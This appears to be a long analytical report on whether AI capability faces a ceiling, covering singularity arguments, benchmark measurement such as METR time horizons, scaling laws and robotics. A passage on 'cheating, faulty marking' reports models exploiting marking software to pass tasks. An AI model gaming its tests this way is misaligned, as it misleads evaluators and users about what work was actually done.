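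Some people have used Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof to argue that AGI is impossible. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky gives the standard answer by asking why the argument doesn't rule out human intelligence too. Most arguments that use a theorem to set a limit on the useful work AI can do have the same problem.

### Diminishing returns

The conjectured limits on AI depend less on theorems than on how AI might improve. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, argues against a technological singularity, which he defines as a machine redesigning itself, after which its intelligence grows exponentially. In his simplest example, each improvement is half the size of the one before. An AI whose intelligence starts at 1 goes to 1.5, 1.75, then 1.875, and never reaches 2 however many times it improves itself.

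Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, correctly replies that shrinking improvements don't always add up to a finite total. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number. Both patterns begin with an improvement of 1/2, but after ten improvements, Walsh's AI is at almost exactly 2 and Yampolskiy's is at about 3. Yampolskiy's AI then needs more than 12,000 further improvements to reach 10. At one improvement a month, that would take about 1,000 years, so growth without a ceiling can be too slow to make a practical difference.

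Walsh also suggests that intelligence may have limits that emerge from its own complexity, as the size of social groups does. The average group size of a primate species rises with its brain size, and for people the pattern gives a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships. The comparison gives little support to the idea of a fixed ceiling, because the limit in this example rises with brain size. Walsh accepts that there's no reason to think people are close to a limit on intelligence, but sees equally little reason to think the limit is far above them. Yampolskiy thinks it may be too far away to matter. He also speculates that physical constants might change over time, which is a much weaker reply.

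Walsh's best argument may be that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at tasks. Learning to recognise speech did not enable systems to improve their own learning algorithms, so researchers had to do that. Yampolskiy concedes that this is probably Walsh's strongest objection, but he answers that a superintelligence would by definition also be better than people at AI research, so it would find any possible improvement. By 2026, AI systems were helping to write the code for their successors, which weakens Walsh's example, but people still set the direction of the research.

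In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, so he was not predicting that AI would stay below human level. He thought people might have to program much of it painfully by hand. If he was right, automation would come without an intelligence explosion.

### Whether intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet's essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argues that a mind can't become much more intelligent by itself, because its abilities come from its body, its upbringing, its culture and the problems it meets. Chollet compares improving only the brain to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting more cars. In his example, someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago would have heard a few thousand words of one language, never learned to read, and faced few intellectual challenges. He adds that modern people with exceptional IQs don't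 solve major problems at an exceptional rate, and concludes that their environment must be holding them back.

Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience, but not that it needs a lot. He also thinks differences between people are a poor guide to what machines could do, because the smartest person has roughly the same brain as everyone else, not one 100 times bigger or a million times faster. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, but that didn't prevent humans, a related species, from becoming much smarter and walking on the Moon.

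The comparison with chimpanzees refutes the claim that dependence on an environment prevents a large increase in intelligence, but it doesn't show that the increase would be quick. Yudkowsky himself guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, with computers no faster than before, progress might speed up only 50-fold. That would still be an enormous speedup, but by that guess, limits in the researchers' surroundings would prevent 95% of the potential gain.

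Chollet's argument applies better to physical trades than to mathematics. A robot can't learn how wet mortar behaves without a lot of data from real mortar or a very good simulation of it. But machines can pool their experience. If learning to lay bricks took 10,000 hours of practice, 100 robots could finish in 100 hours, provided that what each learned was useful to the others. Teaching is harder to speed up this way, because good feedback on lessons can take years to arrive.

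### Thorstad's case against sustained self-improvement

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenges the assumption that AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating rate. Thorstad explains how fast intelligence would have to grow to produce what advocates usually imagine, a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a person. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% annual growth, or 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches 1,000 times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

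Thorstad thinks claims that fast growth will continue need very strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth isn't enough. World population, for example, grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model extended the growth seen up to then and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

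He also argues that growth in AI could slow because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. The farming figures give reason to doubt that a burst of AI research would transform harvests quickly.

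Thorstad's examples all come from research by people, whose numbers grow slowly. Copies of an AI researcher might make up for problems getting harder, as additional researchers did with computer chips. Drug approvals also depend on regulators, so a shortage of ideas doesn't fully explain their decline. Still, Thorstad seems right that anyone who predicts a thousandfold increase has to explain why growth wouldn't slow long before then.

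The argument has little bearing on whether human-level AI would automate most industries, because Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes only what happens after that.

### Good's feedback loop and Ord's analysis

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described the process that Walsh and Thorstad doubt. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out what this process would need to become explosive and what could stop it.

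Economists often describe the loop with the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ

A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly current capability helps further progress. The table assumes the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Time for each doubling | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | The fourth doubling takes 2.8 years |
| 1 | Always the same | Capability doubles every year |
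| 1.5 | 29% shorter than the last | Capability becomes infinite after 3.4 years |

In one version of the model, A measures how efficiently AI uses a fixed amount of computing power, and r equals 1 + λ − β. λ measures how much additional researchers help, given that they duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. Thorstad's evidence about drugs and crops suggests that β can be large.

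Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the equation makes an explosion look too easy because it treats improvement as continuous. In practice, someone or something has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of improvements can happen by any given date, so capability can't become infinite, however large the improvements are.

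Growth can be extraordinary even when a limit keeps it from becoming infinite, as an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff shows. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years their speed would be infinite. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. After four years the researchers would be only 64 times as fast as at the start, but they would then double their speed every month, and a year later they would be about 260,000 times as fast.

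Ord expects something to stop the process eventually and lists six kinds of ceiling. The table sorts them into limits in principle and limits of a method.

| Ceiling | Why growth might stop there | Kind of limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict everything | In principle |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one star to supply energy, and expansion beyond it is slow | In principle |
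| Hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | Of a method |
| Algorithms | The best possible neural network may waste much of its computing power | Of a method |
| Training data | Much knowledge is missing from the data, especially what people can't put into words | Of a method, unless somebody collects the data |
| The first AI | Flaws in the starting system may stall its successors early | Of a method |

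The limit set by training data is the most relevant to ordinary work. A bricklayer can tell by feel that the mortar is too dry, and a teacher knows which two pupils shouldn't sit together. Neither is likely to have written this down, so an AI might become superhuman at mathematics while remaining a poor bricklayer or teacher. Ord adds that much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose results software can mark, so performance may level off on other tasks. But bricklayers and teachers learn these things on the job, and a machine with good enough sensors might too.

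Nobody knows where any of the six limits lies, so they don't show whether AI would stop improving before or after it matched a good electrician. Ord also warns against concluding from them that self-improvement would be slow or safe. If AI made research ten times as fast, even without any intelligence explosion, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Whether language models are the wrong method

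The most active argument for a ceiling in 2026 is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and companies have improved them by using more data and computing power. Several prominent researchers think this approach won't reach human-level intelligence, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

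Yann LeCun said while he was Meta's chief AI scientist that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". He wants systems to build a *world model*, an internal picture of how the world works that they could use to predict the effects of their actions. His method compresses a system's input into a more abstract form and makes predictions about that form, instead of trying to predict every word or pixel. Meta used a version called V-JEPA 2 to control a robot, which moved objects it had never seen.

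David Silver, who led research on trial-and-error learning at Google DeepMind, wants AI to learn from its own experience without imitating people. His program AlphaZero learned chess this way and beat a leading chess engine. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, compares a language model to a net that always has small holes, no matter how tightly it is woven. Like supporters of the abstraction barrier, he doubts that language models alone can produce truly new ideas, and he wants to combine them with systems that handle explicit concepts and rules.

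Driving illustrates these critics' point. The article's author got a driving licence in Florida after 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice on real roads. The comparison is a little unfair, since a learner driver has already spent years seeing and moving around. Slow learning is also less of a problem for driving, because Waymo can copy what its system has learned into every car. It is a bigger problem for a job that differs each time, such as renovating old houses, where there may not be many similar examples to learn from.

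The evidence that language models lack a picture of the world is mixed. Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board anyway. Another team trained models to give almost perfect driving directions for New York, but found that their internal map was full of impossible streets. Cao's claim about new ideas is hard to test. His company says its system proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing, but scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades. When Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to the language model Claude Opus 4.8, it produced something similar that looked passable to them as non-experts.

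Scaling also continues to work, and Transformer finds little hard evidence that it will stop soon. Genewein and colleagues see some theoretical reasons to think the present approach could go far beyond human level. A very large model trained to predict text resembles the prediction half of AIXI, and developers can add planning on top. They call these arguments incomplete and don't rule out a fundamental flaw. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big new ideas.

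If the critics are right, they have found a limit of one method. LeCun, Silver and Cao all think other methods would get further, and have started companies to build them. LeCun's and Silver's have each raised more than $1 billion. Investors who thought no method could reach human-level intelligence would have little reason to fund these companies.

World models would still have to overcome a shortage of data about the physical world. Companies have used vast amounts of text from the internet, but there is far less first-person video of people doing ordinary tasks. Start-ups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with head-mounted cameras. Nobody knows how much such footage a robot would need to learn a building trade.

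A method's limits can also last a long time. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in the late 1950s. By 1971 most of the field had turned to hand-written rules, and neural networks didn't take over until the 2010s, when researchers had much more data and faster computers. If language models stall before they can run a farm or a classroom, the method that eventually succeeds may already exist but could still take decades to work.

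## Whether tests can find a limit

If today's methods have a limit, scores on some tests should eventually stop rising. But scores can also stop rising because a test is too easy, its tasks are too short or its marking is faulty.

### What a pass or a failure shows

An AI that passes a test of reading wiring diagrams can read wiring diagrams, provided it did not memorise the answers or trick the marking software. A genuine pass sets a *lower bound* on the AI's capability, because any limit must lie above that level.

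A failure sets an *upper bound* on an AI's capability only under two further conditions. The test must be sound, so that correct work passes, and the AI must have good *elicitation*, which means the prompts, tools and other aids that bring out its best performance. An electrician who can't wire a house without a screwdriver may still be skilled. It is hard to be sure that elicitation was good enough, since somebody may later find a better prompt.

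An AI can also fail a test by chance. An AI with a 31% chance of success on each attempt would fail eight times in a row about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Eight straight failures are good evidence against a success rate of 50%, but weak evidence against a rate of 20%. Even a 20% success rate could be useful where software can check the work.

### When a test runs out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best system solved about 5% of them when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

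The two scores come from slightly different exams, the original with 50 problems and the later one with 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42% of problems across all of FrontierMath's tiers. Even if the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, so the errors explain little of the rise from 5%.

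Gains on such a test have to shrink as scores approach 100%, even if the AI keeps improving, as in Hutter's example of near-perfect game programs. An AI that started at 60% and halved its errors every year would gain 20 points, then 10, then 5. The same ceiling applies to MMLU, an exam-style test of subjects such as science and law, which *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) uses as evidence of diminishing returns. Yearly gains on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

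AI has little room left to improve on some tasks. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. That limit comes from the task, and it didn't stop AI from learning harder tasks, such as reading whole books.

Once a system gets nearly every question on a test right, the test can give only a rough estimate of its ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how hard a problem Astra can solve without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of questions, so the researchers had to add made-up results for longer tasks to get an estimate. They estimated that Astra could do tasks that take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour. Even the low end is above the 7 minutes they had expected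 AI to pass by 2028.

### How METR measures longer tasks

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, tries to avoid a fixed top score by measuring AI against human working time. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that this isn't how long an AI can work by itself. An AI with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

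METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software. To find out how long a task takes, METR usually times about four engineers and averages the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate. It then runs each AI on each task, typically eight times, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives METR's figures as of 6 October 2026. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.6 and the following success rates:

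| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| 167 hours (about a working month) | 17% |

The last row is pure extrapolation, because none of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours. Only five take 16 hours or more, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. If METR's figures stopped rising around 16 hours, the most likely reason would be a shortage of long tasks.

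*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR increased its number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Going much further would take a lot of human work. For example, timing four engineers on each of 20 tasks that each last a month would take more than 13,000 hours, or nearly seven years of one person's work.

When a model's time horizon is near the length of the longest tasks in the test, small modelling choices have large effects on the estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on these short tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, which kept its predicted success rate high on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve dropped more steeply, and the 80% horizon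 nearly doubled.

Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the time horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. Even if they are, a few tasks can change the estimate a lot.

*How to game the METR plot* gives an earlier case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours. It failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The critique objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from 14 samples.

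Another problem is that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Among longer tasks, there might be another range where difficulty barely changes, which would make progress look sudden, or one where difficulty rises steeply, which would make progress seem to stall. Such a stall would look much like a limit until AI got past it.

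They also found that when an AI tries a task several times, it usually either passes every time or fails every time. This happened in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if task length alone determined the chance of success. So eight failures are good evidence that an AI can't do that task, but much weaker evidence that it can't do other tasks of the same length.

### Cheating, faulty marking and better tools

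An AI can sometimes pass a test by exploiting the marking software. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. The lowest figure would put Sol slightly behind Opus 4.6, which came out months earlier. The highest is nine times as long as the longest task in the test. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

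It is reasonable to count cheating as failure, since a customer who wanted working software didn't get it. But an AI that cheats may also be able to do the task honestly, so the failure doesn't set an upper bound on its capability, although it is a good reason not to use the AI.

Faulty marking can make AI seem to have reached a limit when it hasn't. In SWE-bench Verified, AI models try to fix real faults in published software, and other software tests the repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions.

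That is about 82 problems out of 500. A programmer who solved every problem correctly could be marked wrong on all 82 and score about 84%. If several AI systems stalled near that score, they would appear to have reached the limit of their ability. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which could raise their scores. A model that reproduced the official solution from its training might even pass a check that rejected other correct solutions. Because scores could be too low or too high, they are hard to interpret, and OpenAI concluded that the test was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

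Elicitation made a larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that Astra couldn't solve more than a third of the puzzles.

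The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models, because every model gets the same harness. The 99.9% figure is better evidence of Astra's capability, meaning what it can do under good conditions. Part of that result may be due to the extra software. This matters to researchers who study the model, but a building firm would buy the model and the software together.

### Why growth curves reveal a limit late

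Even a perfect test might give little warning of a limit, because early growth looks much the same under a low ceiling, a high one or none. The S-curve in the earlier example is a *logistic* curve, with the formula

y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the limit, k is the early growth rate and m is the time at which y reaches half the limit. The matching exponential, which grows in the same way at first but never slows down, is

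x = L × e^(k(t − m))

Dividing the logistic curve y by the exponential x gives y/x = 1 − y/L, where L is the limit. So the percentage by which the logistic curve is below the exponential equals the percentage of the limit it has reached.

| Fraction of the limit reached | Gap below the exponential | Early doubling times since the 1% point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.5 |
| 25% | 25% | 5.0 |
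| 50% | 50% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 9.8 |

METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. A single measurement this imprecise can't reliably separate the two curves until AI has reached about half its limit. Combining many measurements helps, but less than it would if METR used different tasks for each AI, because an error in the length of one task affects every AI's score.

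Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the units. In METR's formula, each equal increase in an AI's ability multiplies its time horizon by the same factor, so linear growth in ability is exponential growth in hours. Nguyen and Fithian estimate ability directly as well as in hours. A ceiling on ability would appear in both measures, because the time horizon would stop rising when ability did.

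### An argument that the curve has already bent

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a plateau fits METR's data at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the time horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They put the curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per year stops speeding up, at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

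The two results differ partly because the curves were fitted differently. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the time horizon, so missing a 200-minute horizon by 10% (20 minutes, or 400 when squared) counts 100 times as much as missing a 4-minute horizon by 50% (2 minutes, or 4 when squared). The newest few systems, which have the longest horizons, therefore largely determine the curve. METR used logarithms, which treat equal percentage errors alike, so older systems count as much as new ones. The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a fair comparison.

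Later measurements soon cast doubt on the curve. A logistic curve reaches half its limit at the inflection point, so it cannot double after that. But by Metavert's figures, the horizon of the best systems more than doubled, from about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence intervals for those two overlap, but METR then put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks the forecast first in a "Hall Of Fame" of trends that people wrongly expected to flatten.

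Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies a system's basic ability by the gain from *reasoning*, the step-by-step working that developers began to train AI systems to do in 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve, and the model estimates the inflection point as November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They also prove that, in a simplified model of this kind, a series of S-curves can together look roughly exponential until the last one flattens. If Ge and colleagues are right, progress will level off unless somebody makes another breakthrough as important as reasoning.

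This model gives much the same forecast as METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the jump in early 2026 didn't refute it. Later data would be a better test, but METR's tasks can no longer measure the best systems reliably. A later version of the paper, *Position*, has the firmer subtitle *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though the aim stated in its abstract is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

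Alexander accepts that every exponential flattens eventually. His example of the airspeed record supports the idea of stacked S-curves, because propellers reached their limit and jets then took over. But he thinks anyone who predicts a plateau soon needs a model of what will cause it. Without one, he recommends assuming that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

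s/(T + s)

He dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes T about seven years and gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The estimate depends heavily on that date. Reasoning models had been out for only about 20 months when he wrote, and if they count as a separate trend, the chance is about 55%. Alexander therefore disagrees with Ge and colleagues mainly about whether new breakthroughs will keep arriving, which can't be determined from the shape of past curves.

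### Why a floor on prediction error is not a limit on capability

Another possible sign of a limit comes from *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to show how a model's prediction error falls as developers increase its size, data or computing power. A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its error, called *loss*, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the formula

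loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the amount of training text. As N and D grow, the second and third terms shrink towards zero, but E, the *irreducible loss*, stays the same. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, which is like giving the correct next token a probability of about 18%.

The loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure what comes after "My sister's name is", just as no forecast of a fair coin can do better on average than giving heads a 50% chance, which has a loss of 0.69. The floor, E, mostly measures how unpredictable the text is, and even a mind of unlimited ability would face it.

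A model can also become much more capable while its average loss barely changes. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard engineering problem, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average over all the text falls by only 0.00045. Pilz and colleagues distinguish *performance*, a direct measure such as loss, from *capabilities*, such as solving coding problems. They write that performance improves smoothly with scale, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict.

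The formula does show that scale alone brings diminishing returns. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, halving the second term requires a model about eight times as large, and halving the third requires about 12 times as much text. Developers also train models by trial and error on tasks such as writing working programs, and a floor on the error in predicting text doesn't limit how well a program can run.

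### What undecidability does and does not show

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that it is logically impossible to test for intelligence in general. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which is related to the halting problem. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on a program's outputs and that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no single procedure can examine every possible program and always correctly determine whether it has the property. Such a property is called *undecidable*. For example, no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever print the word "brick".

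Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, rejects the argument that Rice's theorem makes intelligence undecidable. The theorem doesn't cover properties that also depend on how a program works, and some of those are easy to check, such as the number of internal states a simple theoretical computer has. Fox suspects that intelligence depends partly on speed, since a chatbot that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent than one that gave the same answers in seconds. If so, Rice's theorem alone can't show that intelligence is undecidable.

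This doesn't show that intelligence is decidable either, because some properties outside the theorem are also undecidable. Fox concludes that the question remains open until someone defines intelligence more precisely.

Even if Alfonseca and colleagues were right, their result would limit only what an examiner can determine about a machine. The machine could still wire houses perfectly, even if no general procedure could have identified it in advance as intelligent. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for every machine, so people may still be able to prove things about particular ones.

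Most practical decisions don't need a mathematical proof. Builders, for example, rely on exams and past jobs to judge whether a human electrician will do good work. If an AI wired 1,000 varied houses without a fault, a builder could be 95% confident that its fault rate on similar houses was below about 0.3%.

### What would count as a measured limit

In the earlier example of a measured limit, three generations of AI all scored 70% on a sound test of reading building plans, well below skilled people. Before anyone accepted that result, several teams would have to try to raise the scores with their own prompts and tools, and the examiners would have to keep the answers secret and catch cheating.

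The test would also need enough questions. On a 400-question test, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the scores of two systems given different sets of 400 questions could differ by six points by chance. Three flat scores would therefore rule out large gains but not slow improvement. Giving every system the same questions would make the comparison more precise.

No result on these leading tests meets that standard. Scores on FrontierMath have no room left to rise, and METR's test has too few long tasks to show whether progress has slowed. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 had room to rise, and the best one went from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September on the standard harness alone. Current systems have persistent weaknesses, such as difficulty learning continually from experience. Researchers could call one of these a measured limit only if they showed that it stayed the same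 as the systems grew, despite serious attempts to fix it.

One way to keep a test from running out of hard problems is to generate new ones at any level of difficulty. *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings* (Truong and Truong, 2026) proposes a simulated workshop where an AI has to combine materials into a finished object. The examiner can make the task harder by requiring a longer plan, adding constraints or hiding some of the rules. An AI's ceiling is the hardest level at which it succeeds at least 70% of the time. Truong and Truong hold computing power and other resources fixed, so this ceiling isn't yet a measured limit to AI capability, but researchers could repeat the test with more resources to see whether the ceiling moves. Truong and Truong don't name the systems behind their results, so the results are weak evidence about leading AI.

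This approach works best when a computer can simulate the task and check the result. By the end of a year-long test on a real building site, newer systems would probably have replaced the AI being tested.

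## Food production and construction

AI has improved fastest on tests done entirely on a computer. Farming and construction also need a body that can see, grip, lift and cut, and engineers have found these abilities harder to build than reasoning.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation is now known as *Moravec's paradox*. *Tactile Robotics* (2025), a history of touch sensing in robots, compares it with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that his group had found many everyday problems much more complicated than the puzzles adults consider hard.

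The usual explanation is that human sight and movement are the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so people do both without noticing the effort. Algebra is too recent for people to have evolved to do it, so it feels hard, even though it takes a computer very little work.

The paradox still describes leading AI models. *RoboTeam* (2026) had them control groups of simulated robot arms. Each step was as simple as moving one cube, yet the median task took OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol three and a half hours. In one kind of task, with a median of 162 steps, the median failure rate was 23% and the model finished five of nine tasks. In another, where arms had to hand objects over, every handover in the median task failed at least once. The model still completed eight of those nine tasks by retrying, which is easy in a simulation because a dropped cube does no harm.

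One of the two main answers to the paradox is that robots have mostly lacked good control software. Binder argues this by pointing to amputees who farm and weld with simple hooks. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) supports part of this view, arguing that an AI could in theory learn physical intuition without a body, although a body would make the problem much easier. *RoboTeam* also gives it some support. In one run, at least one AI agent was thinking 90% of the time, but at least one arm was moving only 43% of the time, so faster decisions would have shortened the work more than faster arms.

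The other answer is that hands, sensors and training data are separate obstacles that better reasoning would not remove. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a woman who takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and no robot hand has nearly as many. Brooks adds that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industry. The standard robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s.

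The match experiment weakens Binder's view less than it may seem to, because the woman did light the match. On Binder's assumptions, a robot that worked at a quarter of human speed could still pay for itself within a few years. But the woman could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, and the cable of an amputee's hook passes some force back to the shoulder, whereas a robot trained only on video learns nothing directly about force.

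Data may be the harder part of the problem. Brooks argues that AI handles speech, pictures and text well partly because people had already invented good ways to record and transmit them. Nobody has done the same for touch. Robots have far less data to learn from than language models do, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that force and touch data are the scarcest.

Robots can directly use data recorded while a person steers them by remote control, but this data is expensive to gather. Video from cameras worn on people's heads is far cheaper, but human hands differ from robot hands in shape, timing and sensation. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) calls this mismatch the *embodiment gap* and treats hardware as a constraint on everything else, including what data a robot can collect.

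An AGI might design better robot hands, but it would still have to test them. If a hand has to survive a million grips and makes one every three seconds, a single test takes about 35 days. Testing would delay better hands but not permanently prevent them, and engineers could test many designs at once.

Remote control can help tell the two answers apart. If a skilled person who sees and feels only what a robot's sensors detect can do the job with it, and the AI can't, the machine is good enough and the software is the problem. If the person fails too, the hardware is probably at fault, although an AI might eventually control an awkward machine better than a person can. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that remote operators get no good force feedback and that demonstrations suggest a precision of one to three centimetres. That is precise enough for folding towels, which robots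 have learned to do, but not for wiring a socket.

### What general-purpose robots can do

A general-purpose robot can learn many jobs without an engineer reprogramming it for each one. Most now run on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Developers' own tests show progress in unfamiliar places. *π0.5* (2025) tested robots in three homes that were not in the training data, and reports that they consistently succeeded at putting items in drawers, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. *WLA³* (2026), from another team, changed the lighting, the background and the position of objects in six tasks. Its model succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with about 66% for π0.5. Both models had first trained on demonstrations of those six tasks, so the result shows that they can cope with new surroundings but not that they can do new jobs.

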